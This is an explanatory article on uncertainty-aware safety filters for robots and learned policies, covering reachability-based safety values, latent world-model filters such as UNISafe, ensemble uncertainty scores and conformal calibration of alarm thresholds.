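# Uncertainty-aware safety filters and recovery from unseen failures in robot and AI agent policies

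## How a safety filter works and why unseen failures defeat it

A safety filter is a layer of software between a machine's controller and its motors. Each time the controller proposes an action, the filter predicts where that action would lead. If the predicted outcome is safe, the action goes through; if not, the filter substitutes another. Engineers first built such filters for systems whose physics they could write down, such as cars and drones. Many newer filters are neural networks trained on recordings, some of which show failures. These filters can approve an action that leads to a failure none of the recordings contain. Two lines of research address this problem. One has the filter estimate how uncertain its predictions are, so that it can intervene where they are based on little data. The other studies recovery, or how a robot or software agent gets back to a workable situation after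 something has gone wrong.

The task policy is the controller that tries to do the job (a "policy" is any rule that turns observations into actions). Many recent task policies for robots are learned. A diffusion policy starts from random numbers and, guided by camera images, refines them step by step into a short sequence of movements. A vision-language-action policy builds on a network pretrained on images and text, and turns a camera view and a written instruction into motor actions. Neither is guaranteed to avoid harm. A person steering the robot by remote control also counts as a task policy, because the filter checks only the proposed action.

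If a safety filter is perfect and kept separate from the task policy, designers can optimise the policy as if safety did not matter, and they do not have to solve the safety problem again for every new task. *The Safety Filter* (Hsu, Hu and Fisac, 2023) states this as a formal result.

### Failures and the states that lead to them

A designer first defines the failure set, which contains the states that count as failures, such as a car off the road or a toppled tower. A machine can be outside this set and still be unable to avoid entering it. Hsu and colleagues give the example of a drone flying towards an obstacle too fast to avoid it. The unsafe set contains every state from which the machine will fail whatever it does next. It includes the failure set and is usually much larger.

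A car travels at 10 m/s towards a wall 12 m away and can avoid it only by braking. Braking steadily from speed v at rate a, it needs v²/2a metres to stop. On a dry road, where the brakes deliver 5 m/s², the car stops in 100/10 = 10 m, which leaves a margin of +2 m. On an unexpectedly slippery road, the brakes deliver only 3 m/s², so the stopping distance grows to 100/6, or about 16.7 m, and the margin falls to −4.7 m. The car has not hit the wall yet, so it is outside the failure set, but it is already inside the unsafe set.

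A filter whose model contains only dry road still returns +2 here. It would let the car continue for another fifth of a second and brake only when the wall was 10 m away. At 3 m/s², the car would hit the wall at about 6.3 m/s. To avoid the crash, the car had to start braking at least 16.7 m from the wall, a point it passed almost half a second before reaching the 12 m mark. The filter's arithmetic is correct, but it uses the wrong braking figure, and its output doesn't show the error.

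### The safety value

The margin in this example is a simple case of a safety value. Write z for the state and l(z) for the margin at that instant, a number that is positive outside the failure set and negative inside it. The safety value V(z) is the smallest l that the system will meet from z onwards, provided it takes the best possible actions:

V(z) = max over policies of (min over time of l)

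The value is the lowest l reached over time under the best possible actions. For the car, l is the distance to the wall, the best action is full braking, and l is lowest when the car comes to rest. A value below zero means that failure is unavoidable. On the slippery road, the value is −4.7 m because the car would need 4.7 m more road to stop. Computing these values and the sets they define is called Hamilton-Jacobi reachability, after the differential equation that the value satisfies in continuous time. Some of the literature uses the opposite sign, with positive values for danger.

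A program does not need to search through every possible future to find V. The worst moment from now on is either the present one or a later one, which gives the Bellman equation

V(z) = min{l(z), max over a of V(z')}

where z' is the state that follows z after action a. With dry-road braking and half-second steps, the distance to the wall runs 12, 7.6, 4.5, 2.6 and 2.0 m. The car at rest has the value 2.0. The state before it has the smaller of 2.6 and 2.0, and so on back to the 12 m mark, where the value is again 2.0. A near miss at the end of the path therefore reaches the start of it at full size.

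Ordinary reinforcement learning, in which a program learns by trial and error to collect reward, takes a sum over time, whereas this equation takes a minimum. In a sum, good moments can outweigh a bad one. Suppose one route has margins of 10, 10, −1 and 10 along the way, where the −1 is a crash, and another has 3, 3, 3 and 3. A learner that maximises the sum picks the first route, because its total is 29 and the other's is 12. A learner that maximises the minimum picks the second, because its lowest margin is 3 and the other's is −1.

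The equation is hard to learn from in this form. Consider a car parked 5 m from the wall whose only action is to stay there. Its equation reads V = min{5, V}, which every number up to 5 solves, and a learner that begins with a wrong guess of −3 will never correct it. *λ-Reachability* (2026) gives the general reason: the update is not a contraction, which means that repeated application need not shrink the gap between two different guesses. The usual remedy comes from Fisac, Lugovoy and colleagues (2019), in *Bridging hamilton-jacobi safety analysis and reinforcement learning*. It adds a discount factor γ, a number below 1:

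V(z) = (1 − γ) l(z) + γ min{l(z), max over a of V(z')}

With γ = 0.9, the parked car's wrong guess of −3 becomes 0.5 − 2.7 = −2.2, then about −1.5, and keeps climbing towards 5, which is now the only solution. One can read γ as the probability that the episode continues for another step. As γ approaches 1, the solution approaches the undiscounted value.

A discount factor γ below 1 can make the computed value too optimistic. Suppose the present margin is 10 and the best available next state has a value of −1, so failure is certain. With γ = 0.9, the formula gives 1 − 0.9 = +0.1, which is wrongly positive. With γ = 0.99, it gives about −0.9. This is one reason to keep γ close to 1 and to set the filter's threshold slightly above zero.

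For small systems, a computer can solve the undiscounted problem on a grid of states. Ganai, Gao and Herbert (2024), in *Hamilton-Jacobi Reachability in Reinforcement Learning*, report that engineers have applied the grid method in practice to systems of at most six dimensions, because the computation grows exponentially with the number of dimensions. At 100 grid points per dimension, a six-dimensional grid has a trillion points. A neural network trained by reinforcement learning can replace the grid and handle far larger problems, but its values are approximations, so someone has to check whether they are still valid.

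### The switching rule and the backup-set argument

A solution of the Bellman equation also gives a safety policy, which in every state takes the action whose next state has the highest value. This policy avoids failure without regard to the task. The filter predicts the state z' that the task policy's action would produce. If V(z') is greater than a small threshold δ, the filter executes that action. Otherwise, it executes the safety policy's action.

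The rule checks only one step ahead, but it is meant to keep the system safe for good, and the argument that it does so is an induction. A state is recoverable if the safety policy, started there, brings the system without failure to a condition in which it can stay indefinitely, such as standstill. If the car is in a recoverable state now and the filter accepts an action only when the next state is recoverable, then any accepted action leads to a recoverable state. If the filter rejects the action, the safety policy moves the car one step along a path to standstill. The rest of that path still leads there, so the next state is again recoverable. The same reasoning applies to every later step.

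*Safe Reinforcement Learning with Nonlinear Dynamics via Model Predictive Shielding* (2019) turned this reasoning into an algorithm. The argument holds for any task policy, including a neural network of any quality, but it depends entirely on the safety policy and the prediction of the next state.

Filters of this type can interrupt a task policy that would have stayed safe if left alone. As Kim, Menon and colleagues (2026) point out in *Backup-Based Safety Filters*, they check only whether the backup manoeuvre would work. A car 9 m from the wall on a dry road can no longer stop in time, though it might still steer round. If the safety policy can only brake, the filter will step in before the car gets that close, even when the task policy was about to steer. Model predictive shielding is especially strict because it tests a single plan, which is to follow the task policy for one control interval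 and then switch to the backup. A later method called gatekeeper tests many switching times and uses the latest one that works. At a level crossing, where failure means standing on the tracks, braking after one interval might stop the car on the rails, while driving on for two seconds and then braking stops it safely on the far side. Kim and colleagues prove that gatekeeper leaves the task policy alone wherever model predictive shielding does, and possibly in more places.

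Every version of the argument depends on a correct model. On the slippery road, the filter's list of recoverable states includes the car at 12 m, but braking from there does not stop the car before the wall, so the induction fails at its first step. In response to the complaint that guarantees promise "absolute safety", Hsu and colleagues argue that a guarantee states the conditions under which a particular system will not suffer a particular class of failure. Engineers of self-driving cars call these conditions the operational design domain, and list such things as weather, time of day and type of road. Nobody has such a list for a filter learned from data, because its domain is whatever the recordings happened to cover.

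### Latent safety filters

Many failures are easy to see but very hard to describe with equations. For example, nobody has a usable equation for whether an open bag of sweets will spill as a gripper lifts it. *Generalizing Safety Beyond Collision-Avoidance via Latent-Space Reachability Analysis* (Nakamura, Peters and Bajcsy, 2025) extends the safety value to such failures. Its method, the latent safety filter (called LatentSafe in later papers), replaces equations of motion with a world model, a neural network that learns from recordings how a scene changes.

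A world model has two main parts. An encoder compresses the camera image into a list of numbers, the latent state, which takes the role of z. A dynamics model takes a latent state and an action and predicts the next latent state. The dynamics model can run repeatedly on its own output to predict a sequence of future states without a robot or a camera. Researchers call this "imagination".

The researchers first collect observations and actions from successful runs, random exploration and unsafe demonstrations. Labels mark which observations show a failure. The world model learns from the recordings, and a classifier learns from the labels to tell failed latent states from the rest. The classifier's output serves as l(z). Reinforcement learning then solves the discounted Bellman equation using only trajectories predicted by the world model, so failures at this stage cause no real damage. This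 produces the safety value and a safety policy, and no one has to demonstrate how to recover from a bad position. In operation, the filter encodes the current image, predicts the result of the task policy's action and applies the switching rule.

Nakamura and colleagues tested the filter in simulation and on a Franka Research 3, a robot arm common in research laboratories. The hazards included spilling Skittles from a bag and toppling objects in a cluttered scene, which hand-written constraints had not been able to capture. The filter protected both task policies learned by imitation and a person operating the arm directly. Failures still happened on the hardware. On their project page, Nakamura and colleagues attribute many of them to what the cameras could not show. The robot could not see where the Skittles were inside the bag, and the filter occasionally let one or two fall out. A more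 severe failure could occur when the open end of the bag was out of the cameras' view.

The learned value has limits even in familiar situations. Abrupt switches between the task policy and the safety policy can spoil the task, and a filter that made small corrections would be gentler. Nakamura, Bishop and Man (2025), in *How to Train Your Latent Control Barrier Function*, found that existing latent methods produce values unsuited to making such corrections. One cause is the margin function, whose sign shows only whether a state has failed. Another is that reinforcement learning in these methods trains on the safety policy's own behaviour, so the values are least accurate for the actions a task policy would propose. A switching filter can tolerate more of this error because it only needs V to fall on the correct side of the threshold, but it must still judge the task policy's proposed actions.

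### Known and unseen failures

A failure is known if its kind appears in the training data and unseen if it does not. Many failures are unseen because collecting examples of failures means causing them. In *Uncertainty-aware Latent Safety Filters for Avoiding Out-of-Distribution Failures*, Seo, Nakamura and Bajcsy (2025) use Jenga, a game in which players pull blocks from a wooden tower. The tower can fall in many ways, most of which never occur in the training data.

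The filter often does not become cautious in an unfamiliar situation, and a small example from the same paper shows why. A simulated car moves across a plane and controls only how sharply it turns. It must avoid a grey circle and a purple rectangle, but the training data contain no case of the car entering the rectangle. When the researchers had the world model predict a drive into the rectangle, the predicted car jumped out of it and reappeared in a safe place.

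The jump happens because a world model learns to produce latent states like those in its data, and it tends to keep producing them when the input is unlike anything in the data. The data contains no car inside the rectangle, so the model predicts the nearest familiar continuation, which is a car somewhere else. The classifier then receives an ordinary latent state and correctly labels it as safe. The minimum margin over the imagined future stays positive, so the filter approves the action. A detector that examines only the predicted latent state will also miss the error, because the prediction looks normal.

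The Bellman equation makes this error worse because it takes a maximum over actions. Suppose a car is heading for an obstacle that the data cover well, and no action can prevent the crash. Braking has a value of −2 and a left turn −1. A right turn leads into territory missing from the data, where the world model wrongly predicts a harmless future worth +4. The maximum is +4, so a state where a crash is unavoidable gets a positive value, and the error can spread to the states leading up to it. The filter then intervenes too late, and when it does, the safety policy turns right. A gap in the data can therefore make the filter fail to prevent known failures too, as Seo and colleagues also report.

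A filter can miss a failure even when that kind of failure is not new. In *When World Models Lie*, Cao and Bansal (2026) tested a case similar to the slippery-road example. They trained a world model on 1,500 drives of a simulated car among obstacles, with collisions labelled, and then added a patch on which the car moved 1.5 times as fast as it had in training. Collisions and pictures of the car near an obstacle were already familiar, and only the distance the car covered between pictures had changed. The existing latent filters in the comparison, including LatentSafe, reacted too weakly to the change, and the car collided.

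This case is in some ways more troubling than the car that jumps out of the rectangle. More recordings of failures would have helped with the rectangle. On the fast patch, the filter already had examples of collisions but no examples of the car moving at that speed. A careful designer can list the failures worth recording, but it is much harder to list every way a floor, a load or a worn motor might change the motion that leads to them.

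In both experiments the safety value is a single number, so a +2 based on thousands of recorded stops looks the same as a +2 based on an invented escape. To tell them apart, the filter needs a second number that rises where data are scarce. That number is an estimate of epistemic uncertainty, the part of a model's uncertainty that more data would remove, unlike aleatoric uncertainty, which comes from chance in the system itself. Seo and colleagues built their filter, UNISafe, around such an estimate.

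## Measuring what the model does not know

Suppose a car brakes a hundred times on the same gravel road and takes between 14 m and 18 m to stop, because the stones lie differently each time. A model trained on those stops can predict the range accurately, but another thousand stops will not narrow it. This uncertainty is aleatoric. If the same model has to predict braking on ice, and its training data include no braking on ice, the uncertainty is mostly epistemic, and some recordings on ice would reduce it. A filter that intervened wherever outcomes vary would keep stopping the car on gravel, where the model is reliable. The filter needs a measure of epistemic uncertainty, which would be low on gravel and high on ice.

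Gaps in a model's knowledge have several causes. *Out-of-Distribution Detection for Safety Assurance of AI and Autonomous Systems* (Hodge, Paterson and Habli, 2025), a review of ways to recognise inputs unlike the training data, illustrates these with a road-sign detector built for Europe. The detector may fail on a Chinese sign because its designers did not plan for it, or on a rare European sign, which they did plan for, because too few training images show it. It may also fail to learn a sign that is in its data because of how its developers set up the training, and a score that only counts similar examples will miss this last gap.

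### Disagreement in an ensemble

The most common signal comes from an ensemble, a group of networks that learn the same prediction from different random starting weights. Training brings their predictions close together where data are plentiful, but where there are none, the predictions still depend on the starting weights and spread out. The survey *World Models* (2026) describes two systems that use ensembles. PETS plans a robot's movements by sampling possible futures from an ensemble, and Plan2Explore rewards a learning program for visiting places where the ensemble disagrees. A safety filter uses the same disagreement to avoid those places.

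Seo and colleagues train one world model, freeze it, and then train five small networks (ten for the simulated car) to predict the next latent state from the current one and the action. They don't train several copies of the world model because its latent states change during training, so each copy would have to predict targets that keep changing. Computing a prediction and its uncertainty together takes less than 0.1 seconds on a desktop computer. They acknowledge that the uncertainty score describes the small networks and may not match the world model's own errors.

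For each number in the latent state, every member of this ensemble outputs a mean and a spread σ, its estimate of the noise. The simplest score is the total predictive variance, which adds the variance of the members' means to the average of σ². Suppose two members' means are 4 apart. Each is 2 from the midpoint, so the variance of the means is 4. If σ is 1 for both members, the total is 4 + 1 = 5. If σ is 4, the total is 4 + 16 = 20, although the means are still 4 apart. Because noise alone can raise the total, a threshold on it would raise alarms on gravel.

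Dropping the noise term and keeping only the variance of the means does not fully solve the problem. An average over n noisy examples is off by about σ/√n. With 16 examples, the error is about 0.25 where σ is 1 and 1.0 where σ is 4. Networks that each learned from their own 16 examples would therefore disagree four times as much on the noisy surface, even though both surfaces have the same amount of data.

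### The Jensen-Rényi divergence

UNISafe uses a score that measures disagreement relative to the noise. It pools the members' predictions into one distribution, the mixture, in which every member has equal weight. Entropy is a measure of how spread out a distribution is. The entropy of the mixture reflects all the uncertainty, and the average entropy of the members reflects the noise alone. The Jensen-Rényi divergence (JRD) is the difference:

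JRD = H(mixture) − average of H(member)

If every member predicts the same distribution, the mixture equals each of them and the score is zero, however wide that distribution is.

H here is the Rényi entropy, which has an adjustable order α:

H(p) = ln(∫ p^α) / (1 − α)

Seo and colleagues set α to 2, so that H(p) = −ln ∫ p², because this entropy can be computed exactly for a mixture of Gaussians (bell curves). Squaring the mixture produces only products of two Gaussians, each of which has an exact integral. The ordinary entropy of the mixture has no exact formula, and estimating it by sampling is slow when the latent state is large.

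For two one-dimensional Gaussians f₁ and f₂ with means Δ apart and equal spread σ, the integrals of f₁² and f₂² are both c = 1/(2σ√π), and the integral of f₁f₂ is c·exp(−Δ²/4σ²). The mixture is half of each, so the integral of its square is c(1 + exp(−Δ²/4σ²))/2. Subtracting the members' entropy cancels c and leaves

JRD = −ln((1 + exp(−Δ²/4σ²))/2)

With Δ = 4 and σ = 1, the exponential is 0.018 and the score is 0.675, close to the maximum of ln 2 = 0.693 for two members. The two predictions barely overlap, so one observation would usually show which was right. With Δ = 4 and σ = 4, the exponential is 0.779 and the score is only 0.117, although the variance of the means is 4 in both cases.

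The formula depends only on the ratio Δ/σ. In the example of 16 noisy stops, the typical gap between the members grows in proportion to σ, so the ratio and the score stay the same. The JRD can therefore reflect the amount of data without including the noise.

The score depends on the members' estimates of σ, which are also guesses in unfamiliar territory. If networks that were not trained on ice output σ = 4 there, a difference of 4 between their means scores only 0.117, when the filter needs a high number. The score also barely reflects disagreement about the noise itself. Two members with the same mean and spreads of 1 and 10 score −0.09. Seo and colleagues also point out that a Gaussian may be the wrong shape, because it has a single peak, while a block that could fall either left or right has two likely outcomes. Even so, the JRD gave the most accurate safety values overall when they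 compared it with other signals on a simulated car.

### Why the score has to include the action

A density estimate directly measures how common an input is in the training data. A network learns a probability for every point in the latent space, and a low probability means the point is unfamiliar. The result depends heavily on whether the input is the latent state alone or both the latent state and the action.

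A density over latent states alone would not flag the predicted car that jumps out of the rectangle, because the car ends up in an ordinary place. A world model can also make a strange situation look familiar before it predicts anything. *Hallucination in World Models is Predictable and Preventable* (Hansen and Wang, 2026) describes an encoder that was given an image of an unseen maze. The reconstruction had the agent and the goal in the right positions, but the walls came from a different maze in the training data.

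Scoring the state and action as a pair can catch unfamiliar combinations that scoring each separately would miss. Suppose the Jenga recordings show a gripper holding a block inside the tower, and quick sideways sweeps through empty air. Both the state and the action are familiar, but no recording shows a quick sweep with the gripper inside the tower. UNISafe's ensemble takes the state and action together as input so that it can detect such combinations. A density over pairs could also detect them in principle, but it is hard to learn when the latent state has 1,536 numbers, as in the robot-arm experiments.

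Another option is to score the step from one state to the next. *MEND* (Alrasheed, Yazdan Parast and colleagues, 2026) trains a network on real transitions. Random noise is added to the true next state, and the network learns how far and in which direction to move the noisy state to make it plausible again. Given a world model's prediction, the network outputs a correction, and a large correction suggests an error. In two simulated navigation environments, this method reached an AUROC of up to 0.80 without using the action. AUROC is the probability that a randomly chosen false prediction scores higher than a randomly chosen correct one, so guessing gives 0.5.

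This method could catch the jumping car because it compares where the car was with where the model puts it. Alrasheed and colleagues distinguish states that no action could produce from states that a different action would have produced, and the method could miss the second kind. For example, if the model predicts a safe stop for a car that is accelerating, the car could have reached that stop, but only with a different action. Adding a term for the action brought little benefit in their simulators, but this weakness matters more for a filter, which has to distinguish between actions.

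### Comparing predictions with camera images

Reconstruction error is the difference between a camera image and the copy the world model produces by encoding and decoding it. This would expose the wrong maze, because the reconstructed walls do not match the real ones. An ensemble that receives only the latent state cannot make this comparison. But low reconstruction error does not show that the model can predict how things will move. For example, it could accurately reconstruct an image of a road with invisible ice on it and still fail to predict how a car would move there.

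An unusual picture can also be harmless. When Seo and colleagues changed the colour of the target block in Jenga, their ensemble's score stayed below its threshold, so the filter kept working normally. When they changed the scene much more, even the safety policy's action scored above the threshold, and the system halted. Reconstruction error alone cannot identify harmless changes, because it measures how much the picture has changed, regardless of whether the change affects the prediction.

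The gap between the predicted and the observed latent state widens when motion changes. *Novelty Detection in Reinforcement Learning with World Models* (2023) compares two estimates of the present state, one from the world model's memory alone and one from its memory plus the latest image. The score is the Kullback-Leibler divergence, a standard measure of how far one distribution departs from another. While the world behaves as predicted, the latest image changes the estimate little. On ice, for example, a car travels further than the model predicted, and the gap widens. The method raises an alarm when the gap exceeds the gap for a deliberately poor prediction, which the model makes from its initial memory, so no one has to set a threshold by hand.

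This signal arrives only after the action, so a filter cannot use it to choose between braking and steering. The filter also cannot use it to check an imagined future, because no camera image of that future exists. Chance affects the signal too. *Latent World Models For Intrinsically Motivated Exploration* (2020) notes that prediction error can measure novelty only if the model is insensitive to randomness. On gravel, random variation would keep the error high no matter how many stops the training data contained.

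### When the members agree and are wrong

Low disagreement does not prove that a prediction is right. *Biased Dreams* (Berger, Frauenknecht and colleagues, 2026) tested ensembles on the recurrent state-space model, the type of world model UNISafe uses. The researchers trained it on four simulated tasks: swinging up a pole on a cart, and running or hopping with three simple bodies. They did five training runs of a million steps per task, each with an ensemble of five networks. For every run, they chose the ten starting states with the lowest disagreement and the ten with the highest. From each state, the model predicted ten futures of 50 steps without seeing any images. They then replayed the same actions in the physics simulator and measured how far the predicted body positions were from the true ones.

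From the familiar starts, disagreement stayed low for all 50 steps while the position error kept growing. From the unfamiliar starts, disagreement began high but quickly fell to the familiar level, and the error also grew. When the model received images along the way, its predictions stayed accurate from familiar starts and improved from unfamiliar ones. The model also predicted higher rewards in its imagined futures than the simulator gave for the same actions. Berger and colleagues report these results as curves, without summary numbers. Each time step is averaged over 500 samples for disagreement and position error, and over 5,000 for reward.

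They attribute this to imagined futures drifting towards parts of the latent space that the data cover well. The ensemble members agree there because they have all learned what normally happens next. Their predictions may be correct for the latent state they receive, but that state no longer matches the body's real one. When an ensemble worked on joint positions and speeds instead of images, its predictions became unstable and its disagreement rose with the error. The evidence for the drift comes from two-dimensional plots of selected runs, which Berger and colleagues call observations rather than definitive findings. The error curves are firmer evidence, but they may make the ensemble look better than it is, because the researchers used disagreement to pick the unfamiliar starting states. This excluded any strange state on which all five networks agreed from the outset.

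This problem only partly affects safety filters. To check the next action, a filter starts from a fresh camera image and predicts one step ahead, and Berger and colleagues accept that disagreement is informative over one step. However, the safety value comes from longer imagined futures, which run for up to 20 or 30 steps in UNISafe. A filter could record the highest disagreement along the way so that an early peak isn't lost, but this doesn't help when the error builds up over many steps on which the members agree.

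How well disagreement tracks prediction error also depends on the type of action. *The Intervention Gap in Latent World Models* (2026) compared the two in five models trained from different random seeds. When the actions resembled those of the task policy, the rank correlation between disagreement and error was 0.678, where 1 means the same order and 0 means no relation. With random actions, it was 0.027. This limits the use of disagreement in safety filters, which matter most when the task policy proposes something unusual.

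### Evidence that errors are predictable

Hansen and Wang are more optimistic. They trained a world model with 350 million parameters on 200 simulated tasks and tested three signals, none of which needs an ensemble:

- The round-trip residual decodes a predicted latent state into an image, encodes that image again and measures how far the state has moved.
- Flow instability uses the fact that this model refines each prediction in several passes. It measures how much the answer is still changing in the later ones.
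- Inter-seed variance repeats the same prediction with different random noise and measures the spread.

Busy scenes raise all three signals, so each was divided by the amount of movement typical of the task. On 9,000 held-out 24-frame sequences, each signal had a rank correlation of about −0.80 with the quality of the predicted video.

They also tested whether the signals could identify predictions that were no better than repeating the last frame. The signals had AUROCs between 0.92 and 0.94, against 0.73 for the distance to the nearest training examples. But the amount of movement alone scored 0.927, slightly more than the round-trip residual's 0.919. Repeating the last frame is hardest to beat when little moves, and dividing a signal by movement raises it in those same scenes, so some of the signals' performance may come from movement itself. The signals outperformed movement more clearly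 at detecting when the model ignored the action, with AUROCs of 0.87 to 0.89 against 0.80.

Hansen and Wang also tested whether more data would reduce the round-trip residual, as it should if the residual measures epistemic uncertainty. For each of ten new tasks, they collected 50 trajectories with high residuals, then trained the model further on these and data from ten old tasks. The average residual fell from about 3.8 to 1.1. On a scale from 0 to 1, the score of a planner using the model rose from 0.276 to 0.325, compared with 0.362 after training on expert or human data. Training on data from random actions reduced the residual almost as much, to 1.2, but the planner scored only 0.228. The planning scores are rough because each task had only three test episodes.

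The two studies are compatible because they measured different things. Hansen and Wang tested how well a signal identifies which of many short sequences will go wrong, mostly on tasks the model had trained on. Berger and colleagues followed single predicted futures for 50 steps, some of them from unfamiliar starts. A signal can rank sequences well and still fall while one particular prediction goes wrong. The round-trip residual would not obviously fix the drift either, since a prediction that has settled on a familiar latent state should change little when it is decoded and encoded again.

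Hansen and Wang attribute false predictions mainly to a shortage of data and propose collecting more where coverage is thin. Berger and colleagues instead suspect the cause is how these models form their latent states, and doubt that better uncertainty estimates alone can fix it. Whichever explanation is right, collecting more data is an awkward remedy for a safety filter, because the missing recordings are often of the accidents the filter has to prevent.

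### Why the numbers have no fixed scale

An uncertainty score can rank situations correctly and still be too high or too low. *Right Ranking, Wrong Scale* (2026) examined the published ensemble of a robot world model, whose members share part of their network. Using fully independent members instead roughly halved the overconfidence, but their predictions 100 steps ahead were still overconfident by a factor of 5.2. An interval that should have contained the true outcome 68% of the time did so only 15% of the time.

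*Epistemic Uncertainty Is Not the Reducible Kind* (2026) gives a mathematical reason why disagreement has no natural scale, which a model with two weights can illustrate. The model predicts w₁x₁ + w₂x₂, and its only training example has x₁ = 1, x₂ = 0 and the answer 1. Training moves w₁ to 1 and leaves w₂ where it started, because w₂ has no effect on that example. For a new input with x₁ = 0 and x₂ = 1, each ensemble member therefore outputs its own starting value of w₂. If the programmer drew those values with a standard deviation of 0.1, the members disagree by about 0.1. If the programmer used 1, they disagree by about 1, even though the training data is the same and leaves w₂ equally unconstrained.

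In this example, the members agree on the input they trained on and disagree only where they lack data. But many programmers add a penalty that pulls unneeded weights towards zero, which would bring w₂ close to 0 in every member. The members would then agree almost perfectly about an input on which they have no data. Even when disagreement survives training, a score of 0.4 may be routine for one ensemble and alarming for another, so a designer has to find the alarm level for each trained ensemble by running it on recordings it did not train on.

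## Setting the alarm threshold and what the guarantee covers

With conformal prediction, a designer can choose the alarm level from such recordings and know in advance how often it will cause false alarms. The designer picks an error level α, such as 10%. (This α is unrelated to the order of the Rényi entropy.) The next step is to compute a score for each of N held-out recordings, sort the scores from smallest to largest, and take as the threshold the score at position

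⌈(1 − α)(N + 1)⌉

where the half-brackets mean rounding up. With 19 trajectories and an error level of 10%, the position is 0.9 × 20 = 18, so the threshold is the 18th smallest score. A new trajectory that scores higher sets off the alarm.

This works because the new trajectory's score, when sorted with the 19 old ones from lowest to highest, is equally likely to take any of the 20 places, provided the new trajectory comes from the same source as the others. It exceeds the threshold only in place 19 or 20, which has a probability of 2/20, or 10%.

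The argument assumes only that the 20 scores are exchangeable, meaning that every ordering of them is equally probable. Independent draws from a single distribution satisfy this assumption. *Adaptive Conformal Inference Under Distribution Shift* (Gibbs and Candès, 2021) describes the method as a wrapper for any prediction algorithm, because it uses only the ranks of the scores. It therefore works with an ensemble whose scores have no natural scale. But the false alarm rate also holds when the score is useless. If a program gave every trajectory a random number, the threshold would still produce 10% false alarms, and it would catch only 10% of the failures.

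The "+1" in the formula matters when there are few trajectories. With ten, 0.9 × 11 = 9.9, which rounds up to 10, so the threshold is the tenth score. A designer who took the 90th percentile would use the ninth, and the false-alarm rate would be 2/11, about 18%. *Robot-WATCHDOG* (2026), which describes a failure detector for robots, uses the uncorrected percentile and so calls its error level approximate.

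The formula also sets a minimum number of recordings, which is 19 for an error level of 5% and 99 for 1%. With exactly 19 recordings at the 5% level, the threshold is the highest score. *Failure Detection for Surgical Robot Imitation Policies via Flow-Matching World Modeling* (2026) uses this minimum, so a single odd recording could set the alarm threshold for a whole task.

The chosen error level is an average over all the calibration sets the designer might have collected, so the true rate for any one set can be higher or lower. Seo and colleagues point out that the share of familiar trajectories below the threshold follows a Beta distribution with parameters N + 1 − C and C, where C is α(N + 1) rounded down. With 19 trajectories and a 10% level, about one calibration set in twelve gives a false-alarm rate above 20%. Seo and colleagues had 30 calibration trajectories for Jenga, which gives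 this share a standard deviation of about 5 percentage points, and 500 for their simulated car, which reduces it to about 1 point.

### Why whole trajectories are calibrated

The steps within a trajectory are not independent, so 19 trajectories of 200 steps each do not provide 3,800 independent scores. If someone bumps the camera before a run, all 200 scores from that run may be high together. *Foundational World Models Accurately Detect Bimanual Manipulator Failures* (2026) points out that trajectories can be exchangeable even when the steps within them are not. The usual practice is therefore to reduce each trajectory to one number and calibrate on those numbers.

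A per-step false-alarm rate would also be hard to use. If each step had an independent 5% chance of a false alarm, more than 99% of 100-step runs would contain at least one.

The simplest summary of a trajectory is its highest score. If the threshold is the 18th smallest of 19 such maxima, a new familiar run has at least a 90% chance of finishing without an alarm. *Deployment-Time Reliability of Learned Robot Policies* (2026) states a guarantee of this form for new successful runs, calibrated on earlier successful runs. *Failure Prediction at Runtime for Generative Robot Policies* (2025) aims for the same guarantee but calls using the maximum conservative. For example, if the score always peaks when a gripper touches an object, a constant threshold has to be above that peak, which makes it too high for the parts of the task where the score is normally low.

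A threshold can instead change over the course of the task. *Hide-and-Seek in Trajectories* (2026), which studies monitors for vision-language-action policies, takes the average score of successful runs at each moment and adds a band based on how much successful runs usually vary at that point. Conformal prediction then sets the band's overall width. Because the threshold depends on timing, it may fit poorly when a robot does a familiar task at an unusual speed.

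UNISafe keeps a constant threshold but does not use the maximum. Seo and colleagues found that their ensemble's scores were noisy, and that calibrating on the maxima gave a threshold so high that many unfamiliar steps stayed below it. They summarise each trajectory by a high percentile of its step scores and apply the rank formula to those percentiles. The guarantee then has two levels:

P(at least 1 − α_step of the steps stay at or below the threshold) ≥ 1 − α_traj

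For Jenga, both error levels are 10%. With 30 calibration trajectories, 0.9 × 31 = 27.9, which rounds up to 28, so the threshold is the 28th smallest of the trajectories' 90th percentiles. A new familiar trajectory then has at least a 90% chance that at least 90% of its steps stay below the threshold.

This guarantee still allows many steps in a trajectory to exceed the threshold. The Jenga robot's cameras take 15 images a second, so a 20-second trajectory has 300 steps. Thirty of them could exceed the threshold, and the trajectory would still count as good. A designer could raise the threshold to reduce interruptions, but in the simulated car test, moving it in either direction made the safety values less accurate.

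Seo and colleagues argue that a score above the threshold reliably indicates an unfamiliar step, because familiar steps rarely score so high. An alarm's reliability also depends on how rare unfamiliar steps are. Suppose that one step in 1,000 is unfamiliar and always exceeds the threshold, while 5% of familiar steps exceed it too. Then 1,000 steps produce about 51 alarms, and only one is correct. Many false alarms may be acceptable in a filter if they help avoid an accident, but an alarm alone is weak evidence that anything is wrong.

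### False alarms and missed hazards

All the thresholds so far come from familiar or successful trajectories, so they limit the chance of a false alarm but not the chance of missing something unfamiliar. For example, Cao and Bansal added a fast patch to their simulated car's world, and on the run they examined, UNISafe's ensemble score stayed below its threshold until the car collided. This did not violate the conformal guarantee, which covers only trajectories like those in the calibration set.

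Measuring how many failures a detector catches requires testing it on failures. The study of surgical robots calibrated on 19 successful runs per task but needed 320 failed runs in total to measure detection. Its detection rates were measured on the kinds of failure in those runs and give no bound for other kinds.

A designer who has recordings of hazards can calibrate on them instead. Mootz, Amani and Akhavian (2026), in *Measuring the Conservatism of Latent Safety Filters for World Models*, do this for filters that give each proposed action a danger score and refuse it if the score reaches a threshold. They choose a tolerable miss rate β, sort the scores of n recorded hazards, and take the score at position

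⌊β(n + 1)⌋

where these brackets mean rounding down. With 19 recorded hazards and β = 10%, the threshold is the second smallest score. A new hazard that is exchangeable with the recorded ones falls below it only if it takes one of the two lowest places out of 20, which again has a chance of 10%.

Mootz and colleagues' experiment uses a simulated ball in a U-shaped maze. A planner pushes the ball towards a goal, and a block stands in a different place in each episode. An action counts as a hazard if the ball touches a wall or the block during the action or while braking afterwards. They drew one hazard from each of 598 calibration episodes and set β to 2%. Since 0.02 × (598 + 1) = 11.98, which rounds down to 11, the threshold is the 11th smallest score. A β of 2% requires at least 49 recorded hazards, which are easier to collect in a simulator than on a real robot.

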